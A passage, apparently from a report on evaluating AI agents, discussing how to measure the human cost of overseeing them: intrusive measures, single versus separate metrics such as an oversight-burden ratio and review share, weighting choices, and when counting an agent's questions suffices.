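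Simulations are still useful for preparing a study. Before paying 370 people to take part, researchers can use them to check whether the software records every decision and whether an agent behaves as expected.

### When measuring gets in the way

Most of the proposed measures affect the people they measure. A buzzer every few seconds takes some of their attention. A questionnaire after each permission prompt would interrupt them again and lengthen the resumption lag. Asking people how thoroughly they checked one piece of work may make them check the next more thoroughly.

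Comparing two agents under the same conditions only partly solves the problem. A buzzer might hardly affect someone overseeing a simple agent but overload someone who is already struggling with a complicated one. The researchers could then mistake the buzzer's effect for a difference between the agents.

A sensible precaution is to leave out the most intrusive measures, such as the buzzer, for some participants. If people without the buzzer take about as long and catch about as many faults as people with it, the buzzer probably isn't distorting the comparison much. With small groups, this check would detect only a large disturbance. Researchers can also give the NASA-TLX at natural breaks and save questions about individual decisions for the end.

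### One figure or several

A team has to choose one agent even if another takes less time and a third lets through fewer errors. This is the best argument for combining all the costs of oversight into one figure. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) proposes doing this for personal agents:

oversight burden = human work with the agent ÷ human work without it

The numerator is a weighted sum of the work of using, supervising and taking responsibility for the agent, with weights that evaluators choose to suit the situation. A result above 1 means the agent creates more work than doing the task by hand. If the invoice developer spent 42 minutes on the agent and could have written the feature herself in an hour, the burden would be 0.7, counting only time. If she could have written it in half an hour, it would be 1.4. Comparing the agent with manual work is valuable because a study that only compares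 two agents can show which is less burdensome without showing that either is worth using.

A study can also hold quality constant and compare the amount of review needed to reach it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a measure called READY that does this. Two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points needed humans to review 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same 76% reliability. This avoids having to decide how many minutes an error is worth. But the share of cases reviewed doesn't measure effort, because one case may take a minute to review and another an hour.

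The objection to combined figures is that the choice of weights can determine the answer. Turan assigns 50 points to letting through an action that should have been blocked, 5 to letting through one that needed approval, and 1 to an unnecessary review. With those weights, the policy with the fewest points sends almost everything to a person. Turan acknowledges that a less extreme ratio would change this result.

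A combined figure can also hide differences that matter. Zhou, Sun and colleagues scored simulated users from 0 to 100 on how closely they resembled people. GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Maverick had nearly the same overall scores, 73.5 and 73.7. But for reactions to an agent's errors, which matter most in a study of oversight, they scored 88.1 and 66.6.

Ratios can also mislead. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026), a proposal for overseeing AI on submarines, suggests measuring how many problems an operator catches per unit of mental capacity. This rewards using attention well. But if minutes stand in for capacity, someone who catches one fault in one minute scores twice as high as someone who catches five in ten minutes, although the second person may have prevented far more damage. The paper also lists the miss rate as a separate measure,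 which would reveal the difference.

The disagreement is smaller in practice than in principle, because careful researchers who combine measures into one figure also report each measure. Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe their index as a summary and publish every component. Zhang and colleagues reported their attention cost separately from the task reward. They also fixed the weights in their formula before collecting any human judgments, so the judgments were a real test of the formula.

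Recalculating the result with different weights shows whether it is safe to report a single figure. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scored five AI supervisors by the damage they prevented minus a penalty for interrupting. The supervisors ranked in the same order with penalties of 0, 5, 10 and 20, so one figure is enough to rank them. In the invented example, the ranking of protocols A and B reverses at 34 minutes of damage per fault, so any single total would hide the main finding.

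By default, a study should report time, errors, resumption lag and workload separately, and the point at which the preferred option changes. A team that knows how heavily to weigh a missed fault can then calculate its own total. The team should leave workload out of that total unless someone has measured how much extra time people would give up to avoid the strain.

### When a count is enough

A half-day session with 40 people takes about 160 hours of their time, plus the time to label the recordings, so a company that updates its agent every week can't run one for each version. But some of the proposed measures add little work, since software can record times automatically and the NASA-TLX has only six questions. Planted faults add the most work, mainly because estimating a detection rate precisely takes many of them.

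Most updates to an agent don't need the full study. A company could run the minimum set once and check how well the number of questions predicts active time, resumption lag and workload. Suppose that with both the old and the new version of an agent, each question takes about 70 seconds, people resume their work equally quickly, and workload ratings rise and fall with the number of questions. If the next version asks eight similar questions instead of ten, the company can reasonably conclude that people spend about a fifth less time on questions.

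The count stops being reliable when the agent's questions change, so a new study is needed if the agent starts asking in batches, writing longer questions or interrupting at different times. A new study is also needed if the agent moves from experienced programmers to beginners or from test programs to live systems. Even without these changes, the count is worth checking occasionally in ordinary work. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, so a count that works in the laboratory may not work in an office.

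Results about errors need more caution than results about time. If 36 people catch about as many faults with the new version as with the old one, that is weak evidence that oversight is equally good, because a study of that size could easily miss a 15-point drop in the share of faults caught. The company should decide beforehand how large a drop it would accept and keep planting occasional faults until it has enough data to rule out a larger drop.

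How much data is worth collecting depends on how much harm a missed fault can do. Counting questions and providing an undo button may be enough for an agent that renames holiday photos. If an agent can delete a customer database, the company needs to know how often people catch a bad command, even if finding out takes months.
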